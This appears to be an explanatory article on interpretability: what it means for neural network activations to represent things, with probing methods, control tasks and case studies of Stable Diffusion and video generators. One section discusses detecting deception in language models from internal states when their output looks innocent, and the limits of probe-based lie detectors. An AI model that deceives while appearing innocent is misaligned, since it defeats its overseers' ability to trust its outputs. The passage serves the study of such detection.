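# When structure learned in a neural network's hidden layers counts as representation

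## Hidden layers, features and the senses of "representation"

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of numerical stages. Training on examples, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that govern each stage, so nobody knows in advance what the intermediate stages will compute. Researchers often find patterns in these stages that seem to be about something, and they commonly say that the network "represents" that thing. Philosophers and neuroscientists have argued for decades over what would make such a statement true of a brain, and the same argument now applies to machines.

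Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from written descriptions, shows the difficulty. Its first version learned from flat images, with no information about how far away the things in them were. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, nevertheless recovered a depth map, an estimate of how near each part of the scene is to the viewer, from the program's intermediate stages, even while the emerging picture still looked like noise to a human. This leaves open whether Stable Diffusion represents depth. It may work out a layout in depth and generate the picture from that. Or it may compute with things that tend to go along with depth, such as blur and position in the frame, and make no use of the depth map that the researchers extracted.

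### Activations, directions and where to cut a network

A network's hidden layers are the stages between its input and output. While the network processes an input, each hidden layer holds a list of numbers, called its activation. The list is a vector, a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, often thousands. In many layers, each entry is the output of a single unit, or neuron, and early researchers hoped to interpret neurons one at a time. This often fails because a single neuron will respond strongly to several things with no evident connection, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field.

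Researchers therefore look for directions in the space as well. A vector φ picks out a direction, and the projection φᵀh, found by multiplying φ and an activation h entry by entry and adding the results, measures how much of that direction h contains. For the activation (2, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. If the projection is high for pictures with dogs in them and low for other pictures, the direction is correlated with dogs. According to the linear representation hypothesis, directions like this are the effective basic units of what networks encode, and adding more of a direction to an activation shifts the network's behaviour to match. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation, since researchers have also found curved patterns and patterns spread over several interacting subspaces. "Structure" is a neutral word for any such pattern,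 straight or curved, whether or not it represents something.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, splits a neural network S into two parts at a chosen hidden layer. Everything before that layer is the upstream system, which maps an input s to the activation h(s), and everything after it is the downstream system, which maps h(s) to the output S(s). Harding also specifies a task, which is a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is, so that success and failure are well defined.

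In this simplest case, the downstream system receives only h(s). In real networks, information can often bypass a given activation. A language model keeps a separate vector for each word or word-piece in its text, and later layers can draw on many of them. Stable Diffusion runs the same network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time, so the downstream system for an activation in an early pass includes all the later passes.

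### The thin sense and the explanatory sense

In machine learning, "representation" usually just means an intermediate activation. Chen and colleagues define the word that way, although they also ask whether Stable Diffusion uses what it encodes about depth. In this thin sense, any network with hidden layers has representations, even an untrained one with random weights. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, defend the usage as good engineering vocabulary for describing how a network compresses and reworks its input. They object that people gather evidence in the thin sense and then draw conclusions that need a stronger one. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, is more critical of the thin sense and quotes the philosopher William Ramsey, who called counting every causal intermediary as a representation "utterly vacuous".

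In the stronger sense, representing something helps to explain why a system succeeds or fails. Harding gives an invented example in which BERT, an early language model, judges whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suggests that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. The suggestion may be false, but it implies more than the existence of an activation. It implies that some internal state represents the word's part of speech, that the state was wrong about this word, that the mistake led to the wrong verdict, and that the verdict would probably have been different if the state had been right.

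According to Yetman, such explanations are useful because they unify different cases. A squirrel can reach a bird feeder from many starting points and around many obstacles. An account in terms of nerves and muscles would differ for each route, but one that credits the squirrel with a goal and a sense of where things are covers all of them.

In *Intro to the Symposium*, Sprevak and Fallon (2026) introduce a collection of papers on representation in neuroscience and AI, and report "a marked lack of agreement" about what the word means. In one of those papers, John Krakauer and William Ramsey argue that neuroscientists could often get the same predictions and explanations from a plain causal mediator, a state that passes an effect along without standing for anything. In another, Lotem Elber-Dorozko and Devin Gouvêa defend the ambiguity because it leaves scientists more options while they build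 theories. That may suit a young science, but it gives little help in checking a particular claim. Krakauer and Ramsey's objection is more troublesome for the depth case. If changing the depth structure changes the picture, then the structure is a cause of the picture, and the claim that it represents depth has to add something to that.

### Vehicle, content and the trouble with "feature"

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the pattern that does the representing, from its content, which is what the pattern represents. On a street map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the layout of the streets is the content. A representation can be accurate or inaccurate because it has content. An activation taken as a list of numbers is neither right nor wrong, but if its content is that the chair is nearer than the wall, it is wrong whenever the wall is nearer.

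A vehicle carries information about far more than what it represents. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto carries information about which ink the printer had in stock. The map does not represent the ink, because its owner does not rely on that information to find the way.

Interpretability researchers mostly talk about "features", and they use the word both for things inside the network and for things in its input. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collected examples from two influential papers. Chris Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "features are connected by weights", which places features inside the network, but they also wrote of neurons that recognise "dog related features", which are in the picture. Nelson Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 of neurons that respond to a feature such as the colour red, and elsewhere in the same paper described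 features as directions in activation space.

Researchers still use the word "feature" in different senses. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects the behaviour connected with it, so for them a feature is a vehicle of representation that has already passed a causal test. Yetman uses the word for the thing represented. Even among researchers who place features inside the network, some mean single neurons and others mean directions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) traces this ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

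Confusing the senses of "representation" causes problems when somebody labels a pattern. "This model has a coffee feature" may mean that some pattern tends to appear in text about coffee, or that the model represents coffee. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) compares automatically written descriptions of features with the texts that activate those features and with the effects of using the features to steer a model. The descriptions often don't match. Some features that looked like abstract concepts turned out to be responses to particular words in particular contexts. Such a label is a guess about content, and the pattern it names is at most a candidate vehicle for that content.

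Separating content from vehicle leaves the questions of what the network represents (dogs, for example, or only fluffy-looking things) and which part of the network represents it (a neuron, a direction or a region, and in which layer). Williams notes that these questions may call for different methods. Once Chen and colleagues could recover the depth map in Stable Diffusion, they had a promising candidate vehicle, but its content was still undetermined.

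### Information, usefulness, format and use

Several claims are stronger than saying that an activation exists but weaker than giving a full explanation in terms of content. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), written by a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts these claims by four aspects.

- **Information.** An internal state carries information about something when it depends on it statistically.
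- **Usefulness.** The information bears on the system's goals. For a rat that is trying to find its way through a maze, details of wall texture are no help. They become useful if the rat starts looking for a place to climb out, so usefulness is always relative to a task.
- **Usable format.** A downstream system could extract the information. Researchers often take this to mean that a linear readout, a weighted sum like the projection above, is enough.
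- **Actual use.** The state has a causal effect on what happens downstream.

A state can have some of these properties without the others. The signals that leave the retina contain very useful information about which object a person is looking at, but no simple readout can extract it until later stages of the visual system have reworked the signal. The rat's brain might hold wall texture in a form that is easy to read out but has no bearing on its route. And a state could carry useful information in a convenient format while nothing downstream responds to it. Whether a format is convenient also depends on the reader. Only someone with the key can read an encrypted file, and by the same reasoning the retina's signals are usable for the visual system that has learned to decode them.

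Baker and colleagues then distinguish three levels at which researchers work with the concept. At Level 1, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so heart rate represents excitement. This is close to the thin sense, and it suits mathematical work on what successive layers preserve and discard. It is also very permissive, since effects represent their causes, and green leaves therefore represent past sunlight. Moreover, a state cannot misrepresent anything at this level. People who put on prism glasses that flip the image reach to the wrong side of an object, yet their visual signals carry as much information about its location as before.

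Level 2 requires potential use, meaning that the information is useful, in a usable format, or both. Most studies that use a linear classifier to read a property out of a hidden layer belong here. They support an account of how a system could work, but leave open whether it does work that way. The answer depends on the researcher's assumptions about the system's tasks and what its later stages can decode.

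At Level 3, a representation is a state that the system uses. When a person judges which way a field of moving dots is drifting overall, many states in the nervous system carry information about direction, but only those that affect the judgement count as representations. The best evidence that a state has this effect comes from intervening on it. Level 3 also has drawbacks. It excludes states that will matter only after more learning, such as a foreign phrase that someone has memorised by sound but does not yet understand. We can also establish that a state matters without being sure what it represents. Biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and triggers the strike at prey, but they still disagree about whether the content is closer to "frog food" or to "small moving object".

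Baker and colleagues insist that Level 3 is no more correct than Level 1 and that each serves its own kind of research. At a 2024 conference, they asked visitors to their poster which level matched how they think about representations and which matched what they publish. Some placed their thinking at a higher level than their publications, and nobody placed it lower. The poll was informal, but it suggests that some researchers care about use but publish evidence of something weaker.

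In *Representation with a capital 'R'*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) use "representation" for the way a system encodes information and "Representation" for information that the system functionally uses. They want their field to move towards the second sense. Their standard example is the face-selective part of human visual cortex. Experimenters can tell from its activity whether a person is looking at a house or a chair, but if that activity contributes nothing to recognising houses and chairs, it does not Represent them.

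Prince and colleagues fitted two linear models that use activations from one layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, to predict how strongly a face-selective brain region responds to a picture. One model could spread weight freely over the units, while the other had to use few units and only positive weights. On 1,000 new images the two predicted about equally well. The researchers then silenced the 1% of units that mattered most to each model and checked which of 1,000 image categories AlexNet became worse at recognising. The two patterns of damage were only weakly correlated (0.149). Several of the categories most affected under the sparse model, such as trombones and balance beams, have pictures with faces in them. Those most affected under the other model included container ships and poles. The brain data came from one person and the silencing took place in AlexNet, so the result cannot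 settle which model is truer to the brain. It does show that two models can predict a brain region's responses about equally well and still imply very different accounts of how those responses are used.

This matters more for the depth puzzle than the even-handed treatment of the levels might suggest. A researcher's ability to extract depth depends partly on the decoder they use, but whether depth is available to Stable Diffusion depends on what its later layers and later passes do with the structure, which is a Level 3 question.

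### Claims about what a model knows or intends

The same gap appears, with higher stakes, when researchers say that a language model knows something or is trying to deceive. Some hope to use interpretability to detect deception from a model's internal states when its output looks innocent. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that, on the standard philosophical view, to deceive is to cause a false belief intentionally, and to lie is to assert something that one does not believe. An internal state that correlates with the falsity of a sentence is neither a belief nor an intention. Yet Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who trained classifiers to predict whether statements are true from a model's activations, called their 2023 paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann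 replied that a state carrying information about truth counts as a belief only if it also drives behaviour appropriate to that content. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that researchers need targeted interventions to find out whether a detector of deceptive reasoning has raised a false alarm.

Even a representation in the explanatory sense would not show that a system believes what it represents. A system that represents the house as being on fire might believe that it is, or might intend to set it on fire, and Williams and colleagues note that researchers have hardly begun to investigate how networks could realise that difference. Baker and colleagues allow that a system could have representations at all three levels and still lack beliefs or understanding. The gap matters for lie detection, because jokes, role play and fiction are full of false statements that are not lies. A lie detector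 that responds only to falsehood could flag a villain's dialogue in a short story.

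## Carrying information: what a successful probe shows

Lie detectors of this kind are probes, small classifiers or regressors that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations while keeping the network fixed. If a probe predicts the property well on new inputs, the activations carry information about it. Carrying information is the weakest condition that a representation might have to meet, and the easiest to define exactly.

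### From a probe's loss to mutual information

Suppose that the property Z is whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and that half the sentences are of each kind. The uncertainty about Z is its entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), which here comes to 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(Z|h) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activation h. The mutual information between the two is the difference:

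I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

The mutual information between the activation and whether the subject is singular is 1 bit if the activation always determines the answer, and 0 if the two are statistically independent.

We can't calculate H(Z|h) directly for a real network because it depends on the true probabilities p(z|h), which are unknown. A probe supplies its own probabilities g(z|h) instead. Its cross-entropy loss L is the average of −log₂ g(z|h) for the correct label, so it is low when the probe gives correct labels high probability. This loss bounds the mutual information.

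1. Multiplying and dividing by p(z|h) inside the logarithm splits the loss into two averages: L = E[−log₂ p(z|h)] + E[log₂ (p(z|h)/g(z|h))].
2. The first average is H(Z|h).
3. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's, averaged over activations. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two match.
4. Therefore L ≥ H(Z|h), and I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − L.

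Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this to the multilingual version of BERT. In their English texts, the entropy of a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits, and their best probe had a loss of 0.23 bits. BERT's activations therefore carry at least about 3.38 bits of information about part of speech. (The loss on a finite test set is itself an estimate, so the bound is approximate.)

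The bound is only a lower bound. A poor probe gives a low value, which is compatible with any larger amount of information in the activations, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is missing.

Harding's Information criterion builds on this bound. It requires that h(D), the whole pattern of activations that a system produces on the inputs of a task D, bears information about Z. Operationally, the criterion holds if and only if we can find a successful probe, meaning one whose average loss on held-out inputs falls below some threshold. The criterion applies to the whole pattern because a single activation does not vary with anything. It is relative to the task. If every sentence in D had a singular subject, H(Z) would be zero, so h(D) could not carry any information about Z. This is only the first of Harding's three criteria; the others concern use and the possibility of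 error.

### What the input already contains

According to the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, processing a signal can lose information about a property but cannot add any. An activation h depends only on the input s, so I(Z;h) ≤ I(Z;s) for any property Z, and whatever a probe finds in a hidden layer was already in the input. Pimentel and colleagues added that if a network never gives two different sentences the same activations, someone could in principle work back from the activations to the sentence, so the activations would contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

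Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT has this property. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that transformer language models have it both before and after training. They also ran billions of tests on six models without finding two texts that produced the same activations, and they wrote an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input text from the activations. A language model's activations therefore carry full information about whether the input contains an even number of e's, and about every other property that the text determines. Because this holds for every such property, showing that activations carry information about one of them doesn't show that the model uses it.

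The fact that information survives from layer to layer doesn't show that representation does too. Influential accounts of deep learning describe each layer as turning the representation below it into a slightly more abstract one. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, tests this idea with a photograph of a painting of an orchard. A photograph of the whole painting preserves most of its visual information, but it is still a photograph of a painting, not of an orchard. If someone painted a picture of the photograph, photographed the new painting and kept repeating the process, some information about the original would presumably survive. By the same reasoning, if each layer represents the layer before it, then the last layer represents the first, but it doesn't follow that any layer represents something in the world.

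Duede's example of the mistake is a materials science study of a network that predicts how much energy it takes to form a compound. The researchers saw that the first layer grouped chemical elements by their place in the periodic table and that later layers corresponded more to interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of the domain. Duede objects that the researchers assumed what they needed to show, which is that the layers represent these chemical facts at all.

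The orchard example shows that preserving information does not guarantee preserving content, but it does not show that content is never preserved. A photograph of a street map can guide a walker as well as the map itself, and for that walker it represents the streets. The difference is in how someone uses the photograph, which measuring its information would not reveal. Duede's argument also concerns the kind of representation in which a scientific model corresponds to its target, and Duede accepts that hidden layers represent in a functional sense.

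### Control tasks

A probe is itself a trained model, so a powerful one can compute a property that the network never made explicit. If the activations preserve the words of a sentence, a large enough probe with enough training data could learn to parse the sentence by itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for part of speech, using 45 labels. For the control task, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because these labels have nothing to do with language, a probe can get them right only by recognising each word from its activation and memorising the label. Their measure, selectivity, is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

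Hewitt and Liang compared a linear probe to a small neural network with one hidden layer. They ran both on ELMo's two layers and on an untrained network that took ELMo's basic word vectors as input.

| Activations | Linear probe: accuracy (%) | Linear probe: selectivity | Neural probe: accuracy (%) | Neural probe: selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
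| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

The accuracies are almost the same throughout. By accuracy alone, ELMo's second layer seems to offer hardly more than random weights. The selectivities differ much more. On the first layer, the neural probe beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task, but it also got 92.8% of the random labels right, against 71.2% for the linear probe, so its slight advantage may come from its own capacity. Selectivity was highest on the second layer, which suggests that probes there rely less on recognising individual words and more on something the network computed.

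The neural probe also made a distinctive error, often labelling singular names that end in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspected that it was detecting a plural ending and a proper name separately, then combining them into a distinction of its own. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio had earlier compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang preferred to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials.

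Pimentel and colleagues disagreed with much of this. If the aim is to estimate mutual information, the most accurate probe always gives the tightest bound, and there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations encoding the answer. In their view, the errors on names are a reason to use a better probe. They also objected that selectivity penalises memorisation, although memorising words is a large part of knowing a language.

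Pimentel and colleagues proposed comparing the activations with a degraded version, such as one fixed vector per word that ignores context. BERT gave higher estimates of information about part of speech than simple word vectors in only five of eleven languages, and at most 12% more information about grammatical relations. Some of the estimated gains were negative. True gains can't be negative, because BERT's activations already determine which word is present, so the probes must have failed to extract all the information. They concluded that researchers should study how easy information is to extract rather than how much of it there is.

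The two remedies, randomising the labels and randomising the activations, are more alike than the dispute makes them seem. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) starts from the same decomposition, L = H(Z) − I(Z;h) + KL. When one layer gives a lower loss than another, either it carries more information or the probe fits it better. Both remedies correct for the quality of the fit, with nearly identical errors. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the correlation between the two criteria was low (0.16 for English), but the accuracy-based and loss-based versions of a single criterion correlated about as weakly.

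Control tasks can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that uses prompts to get a model to do a probing task. The method reached 74.48% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. Success on random labels may partly reflect what is available in the activations, not just the probe's capacity.

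Researchers still use control tasks, and the better recent work adapts them to the shortcut a probe is most likely to take. Barez and colleagues present selectivity as the baseline for judging a probe's accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when transplanted into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore assigns a single random label to all the states at a position, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes at the layers of main interest beat the shuffled control. On a measure where chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1, Llama 3.1 8B's probes won by 0.284 on average, and those for Qwen 2.5 7B by 0.263.

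### Linear probes as a stand-in for usable format

If nearly all the information in the input survives, it is more useful to ask what later layers could easily extract. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe. This is a good choice because a unit in the next layer typically starts by computing a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so a single unit could pick up anything that a linear probe can read.

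Harding distinguishes two uses of a probe. A probe can be a proxy for the downstream system, in which case it should decode the property in a way that the downstream system plausibly could. It can also be a locator, used to find the layers where a property is easiest to extract. A deliberately weak probe is a good locator even if the network itself decodes the property in a more complicated way. If a linear probe succeeds only in the middle layers, researchers know where to look, but not whether or how the later layers decode the property.

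*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines ease of extraction more directly, as how much an agent can learn about a property from a limited amount of data. This quantity doesn't obey the data-processing inequality, so it can rise from one layer to the next when processing makes a property easier to learn. That is closer to what people mean when they say a network "extracts" something from its input.

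A network can use information that no linear probe would find. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, give the example of homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The calculation is systematic even though the format is designed to be unreadable. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar constraints may push learning systems towards simpler formats. That would explain why linear probes work as often as they do.

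Linear probes can also succeed on networks that have learned nothing. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, draw on the known result that, given enough random nonlinear functions of the input, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth property. In their simulation, two hidden coordinates generated each input, and a linear probe could recover both almost perfectly from an untrained network only about 100 units wide.

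Training made more difference in DINOv3, a large vision model. Kutluozen and colleagues drew scenes containing four people and two animals and used linear probes to predict their positions. The probes explained 88% of the variance in position with the trained model and 33% with the same architecture and random weights. Tuning the probe for the random network raised the 33% to 66%. Training clearly improved the predictions, especially for the small animals, but reporting the 88% without the untrained baseline would greatly exaggerate its effect.

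### When a network has learned a model of the world

Researchers sometimes go beyond single properties and claim that a network contains a model of the world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, express this claim as a condition on four maps and illustrate it with an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner.

- An observation map α takes the world w, here the real living room, to the data, here the camera's images.
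- The upstream part of the network, h, takes the data to an activation.
- A readout g takes the activation to a model state, here the robot's position on a floor plan.
- A modelling map φ takes the world straight to the same model state.

The activation contains a world model if φ(w) = g(h(α(w))), at least to a good approximation. Reading the robot's position out of the network then gives the same answer as working it out from the room.

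Without further restrictions, every network would count as having a world model, because anyone could choose an arbitrary readout g and define φ as whatever results from the longer route. Li and colleagues therefore require both g and φ to come from classes of simple functions that the researcher fixes in advance. For g, these might be linear functions or the value of a single neuron. For φ, when the world is too complicated to describe mathematically, they accept functions that a person can easily understand and apply.

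A real example is the sentiment neuron, which Alec Radford and colleagues found in 2017 in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Here the world is the reviewers and their feelings, and the observation map is the writing and collecting of reviews. The readout g is the value of one neuron, and φ is a human reader's judgement of the writer's sentiment. The two agree so well that this neuron was a state-of-the-art predictor of sentiment. The researchers could also make the network write positive or negative text by fixing the neuron's value, which meets a further, causal condition in Li and colleagues' scheme.

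A world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function of the raw data gives the same result. If linear readouts of an activation and of the camera image both recover the floor plan, the network does not count as having learned it. Data often contain more structure than people expect. Counts of how often words occur near each other, for example, already encode gender differences and the relation between countries and their capitals in roughly linear form. If a network received such counts as input, finding these relations in its hidden layers would not show that it had learned them.

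Li and colleagues apply this caution to Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark's 2023 finding that linear probes can recover the locations of places from language models' activations. They think more work would be needed to show that this world model is learned. The condition is hard to apply here. A running language model receives a short text rather than a table of counts, so it must have absorbed any such statistics during training. Whether its world model counts as learned depends on whether "the data" means the text it is reading or everything it was trained on.

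Time series can also mislead. Floris Takens proved that a long enough run of readings of a single quantity usually contains a faithful copy of the full state of the system that produced it. A network that receives such readings may seem to have reconstructed a hidden world when the reconstruction was already in its input. If the data and the activation have very different numbers of dimensions, linear functions of the two are not equally powerful, so Li and colleagues suggest comparing the trained network with a random function that produces activations of the same size.

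Some researchers already compare probes with classifiers that use the input directly. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) describes probes for moral content in language models. On its most demanding dataset, a probe must score at least ten percentage points higher than a classifier given only weighted word counts. This requirement is a version of the "learned" condition, though it rules out only explanations based on which words occur.

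Li and colleagues also define an emergent world model as one that is not a simple function of the network's output. Researchers who train a network to report sentiment should expect to find sentiment in its last layers.

### Large signals and important ones

A world model in this sense may take up very little of an activation. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also predicted the activations from the positions of the people and animals. The positions explained 18% of the variance in the activations for DINOv3 and 2% for its untrained twin. Among three sizes of DINOv3, positions were easier to decode from the larger models but explained a smaller share of their variance. The researchers recommend that anyone who claims a linear representation report this share along with the probe's accuracy, and test whether a probe trained on one style of picture works on another. In their own test, the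 average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles for the trained model, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one.

Variance is a poor guide to what a network uses. Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network that learned to output two independent properties of its input, one an easy linear function of the input and the other a complicated nonlinear function. The network learned both perfectly and generalised to new inputs. Both properties had the same role in the last hidden layer, where each fed a simple linear classification. Yet the linear property explained more than 50% of the variance in that layer's activations, and the nonlinear one only about 5%.

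Part of the reason is that networks tend to learn simple properties first, and whatever they learn first takes up more of the activations. Training the network on the hard property first narrowed the gap. There are also more ways to encode a nonlinear property. The exclusive-or of two inputs, which is true when exactly one of them is true, can be computed with several different sets of intermediate boundaries, and these don't translate into one another. A large network may use several at once, which spreads the signal over many dimensions.

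A linear probe could still find the hard property in this network if someone thought to look for it. Methods that search for whatever stands out are more likely to miss it. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, showed clear clusters for the easy property and almost no trace of the hard one. Comparisons between networks were similarly misleading. A network trained on both properties looked very much like one trained only on the easy property, and quite unlike one trained only on the hard one.

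Intervening on activations doesn't fully solve this problem, because researchers usually use the same methods to choose what to intervene on. They may confirm that an easily visible structure affects the output and never test a fainter one that matters just as much.

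## Structure with apparent content inside generative models

Generative models learn to produce data such as pictures or text, or to predict the next piece of it. Their training data seldom come with labels for depth, gravity or the position in a game, so finding these inside a trained model is striking. Researchers may locate a structure in particular layers, decode a property from it with a probe, or change it during a run and measure the effect on the output, but many studies stop at decoding.

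### Depth and foreground in Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion works on a latent, a compressed grid of numbers that a separate network, the autoencoder, can expand into a picture. The program starts from a latent of pure noise. At each step, the main network uses the prompt to predict the noise in the current latent, and the program removes part of it.

Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures in 15 steps each, using a different prompt and starting noise for every picture. The pictures showed no real scene whose depth could be measured, so the researchers labeled the finished pictures with MiDaS, a network that estimates relative depth, and TRACER, a network that outlines the most prominent object. They discarded offensive, distorted and depthless pictures, along with those in which TRACER found no object, and kept 246 for training probes and 371 for testing. A probe's accuracy is its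 agreement with MiDaS or TRACER about the finished picture, even when the activation comes from an early step.

The clearest structure was in the self-attention layers, which can combine information from the whole picture. The researchers trained a separate depth probe for every layer and step. At each grid position, the probe computes one weighted sum of the activation. At the last step, its average error (root mean squared error on the relative depth scale) was 0.47, compared with 0.95 for the best depth probe on a network with random weights. For the foreground, they compared the probe's outline A with TRACER's outline B using the Dice coefficient, 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|), which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The coefficient was 0.85 for the trained network and 0.30 for the random one.

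Most of this accuracy appeared within the first five steps. The foreground probe could already outline the main object at the second step, and the depth probe showed the layout of a hotel room at the fifth. MiDaS, run on the partly denoised pictures, failed until step 11. Probes on the autoencoder's activations also did badly at step 5, with a depth error of 0.96, against 0.53 for the main network, and a foreground overlap of 0.15, against 0.84. Even when the latent was finished, the autoencoder's depth error was 0.84. Depth is far easier to read from the main network than from the latent.

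Chen and colleagues then tried changing the structure by moving the foreground outline 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, and gradually adjusting the activations until the probe's output matched it. They left the weights, prompt, random seed and starting noise unchanged. They edited the activations during the first five steps, with five different moves for each test picture. The median overlap between the intended outline and TRACER's outline of the new picture was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the unedited pictures. For depth, they moved the whole depth map in the same way and edited the activations during the first three steps. The median error relative to the moved map was 0.63, compared with 1.02 without the edit.

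These edits clearly affected the pictures, but moving a depth map across the frame changes where things are rather than how far away they are. In a smaller experiment that comes closer to testing depth, the researchers copied an object's depth map to another part of the scene and set it farther and farther back. A second object appeared there and receded, and in some pictures it also became blurred. The researchers had shrunk the copy in the map to respect perspective, which explains the object's smaller size, but the map contained nothing about blur. Later processing may turn distance into blur, as a camera with a shallow focus does, or the direction that the probe found may partly encode blur. The examples were made by hand and are too few to decide between these explanations.

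MiDaS and TRACER supplied the labels for training the probes and were also used to evaluate the edited pictures, so any bias in them could affect both steps. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of the newer image generator FLUX.1, avoids this problem by using human annotators. They saw pairs of pictures generated from the same seed, one of them edited through an internal feature, and answered a fixed question without knowing which was which. Half of the ten experiments had three annotators, whose agreement was good (0.71 to 0.80, corrected for chance). The researchers found their cases by looking through about 2,000 features, so even strong effects would not show how common such features are.

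### Which scene properties are easy to decode

In *What Does Stable Diffusion Know about the 3D Scene?*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023) used annotated photographs, which avoided the problem that generated images have no real scene to check against. They added noise to a photograph's latent, ran the network on it once, and averaged the activations over each marked region. They then used a linear classifier on the difference between two regions' averages to predict, for example, whether the first region is farther away than the second or whether one is the other's shadow. They chose the layer and noise level that worked best on separate validation images.

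The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, as percentages. Each score is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen "yes" pair above a randomly chosen "no" pair, so guessing gives 50. DINOv2 is a vision model that doesn't generate pictures, and VQGAN is an older image generator.

| Question about two regions | Stable Diffusion | DINOv2 | VQGAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the first farther away? | 99.6 | 99.7 | 91.8 |
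| Are they on the same plane? | 96.3 | 94.5 | 81.3 |
| Are they an object and its shadow? | 95.4 | 95.8 | 89.0 |
| Does the second support the first? | 92.1 | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Are they on perpendicular planes? | 86.0 | 82.1 | 62.0 |
| Are they parts of one object, split by something in front? | 84.8 | 84.4 | 78.4 |
| Are they made of the same material? | 83.6 | 83.5 | 65.5 |

Zhan and colleagues singled out material and occlusion as weak areas. In one failure, the classifier missed that two regions were both fabric, and in another it missed that two visible pieces belonged to the same sofa. They suggested that the network may not model these properties well, or that a linear probe may be too simple to extract them. The classifier did little better on perpendicular planes, although Zhan and colleagues count scene geometry among the network's strengths.

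The near-perfect score for depth is less impressive than it looks, because every model in the table scored above 90 and the task is only to judge which of two regions is farther away. In photographs of rooms, things lower in the frame tend to be nearer, so the classifier may have achieved much of its score from position alone. The comparison includes a random classifier but no untrained network, although probes trained on untrained networks can be surprisingly accurate. Zhan and colleagues also left the activations unchanged, so their study doesn't test whether the model uses the information they decoded. They did locate the structure quite precisely, since all seven properties were easiest to decode from the same layer in the second half of the network.

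### Physics in video and motion generators

More recent studies look for physics in models that generate movement. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) describes probes that use the activations of three video generators to distinguish physically plausible videos from implausible ones. According to its subtitle, video diffusion models sometimes "know more than they show". The probes often did better than probes on models designed for understanding video, but probes on the autoencoder's latents did no better than chance.

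Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, looked for specific quantities instead of overall plausibility. They used a physics simulator to make 200 videos each of a rolling ball, colliding balls and a projectile, so they knew every speed and force exactly. They added noise to the videos, gave them to three large video generators along with the clean first frame, and fitted linear probes to the activations. They also fitted probes to the noisy input, to find out what the networks had added to the information already there.

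Gravity gave the clearest result. It can't be read from a single image because it shows only in how an object's speed changes. Linear probes on one frame's part of the clean latent explained 7 to 12% of the variance in gravity, while probes on the matching activations explained 41 to 81%. The information was concentrated around the moving object. Probes that used only the 1 to 2% of positions nearest to it did better than probes that averaged over the whole video.

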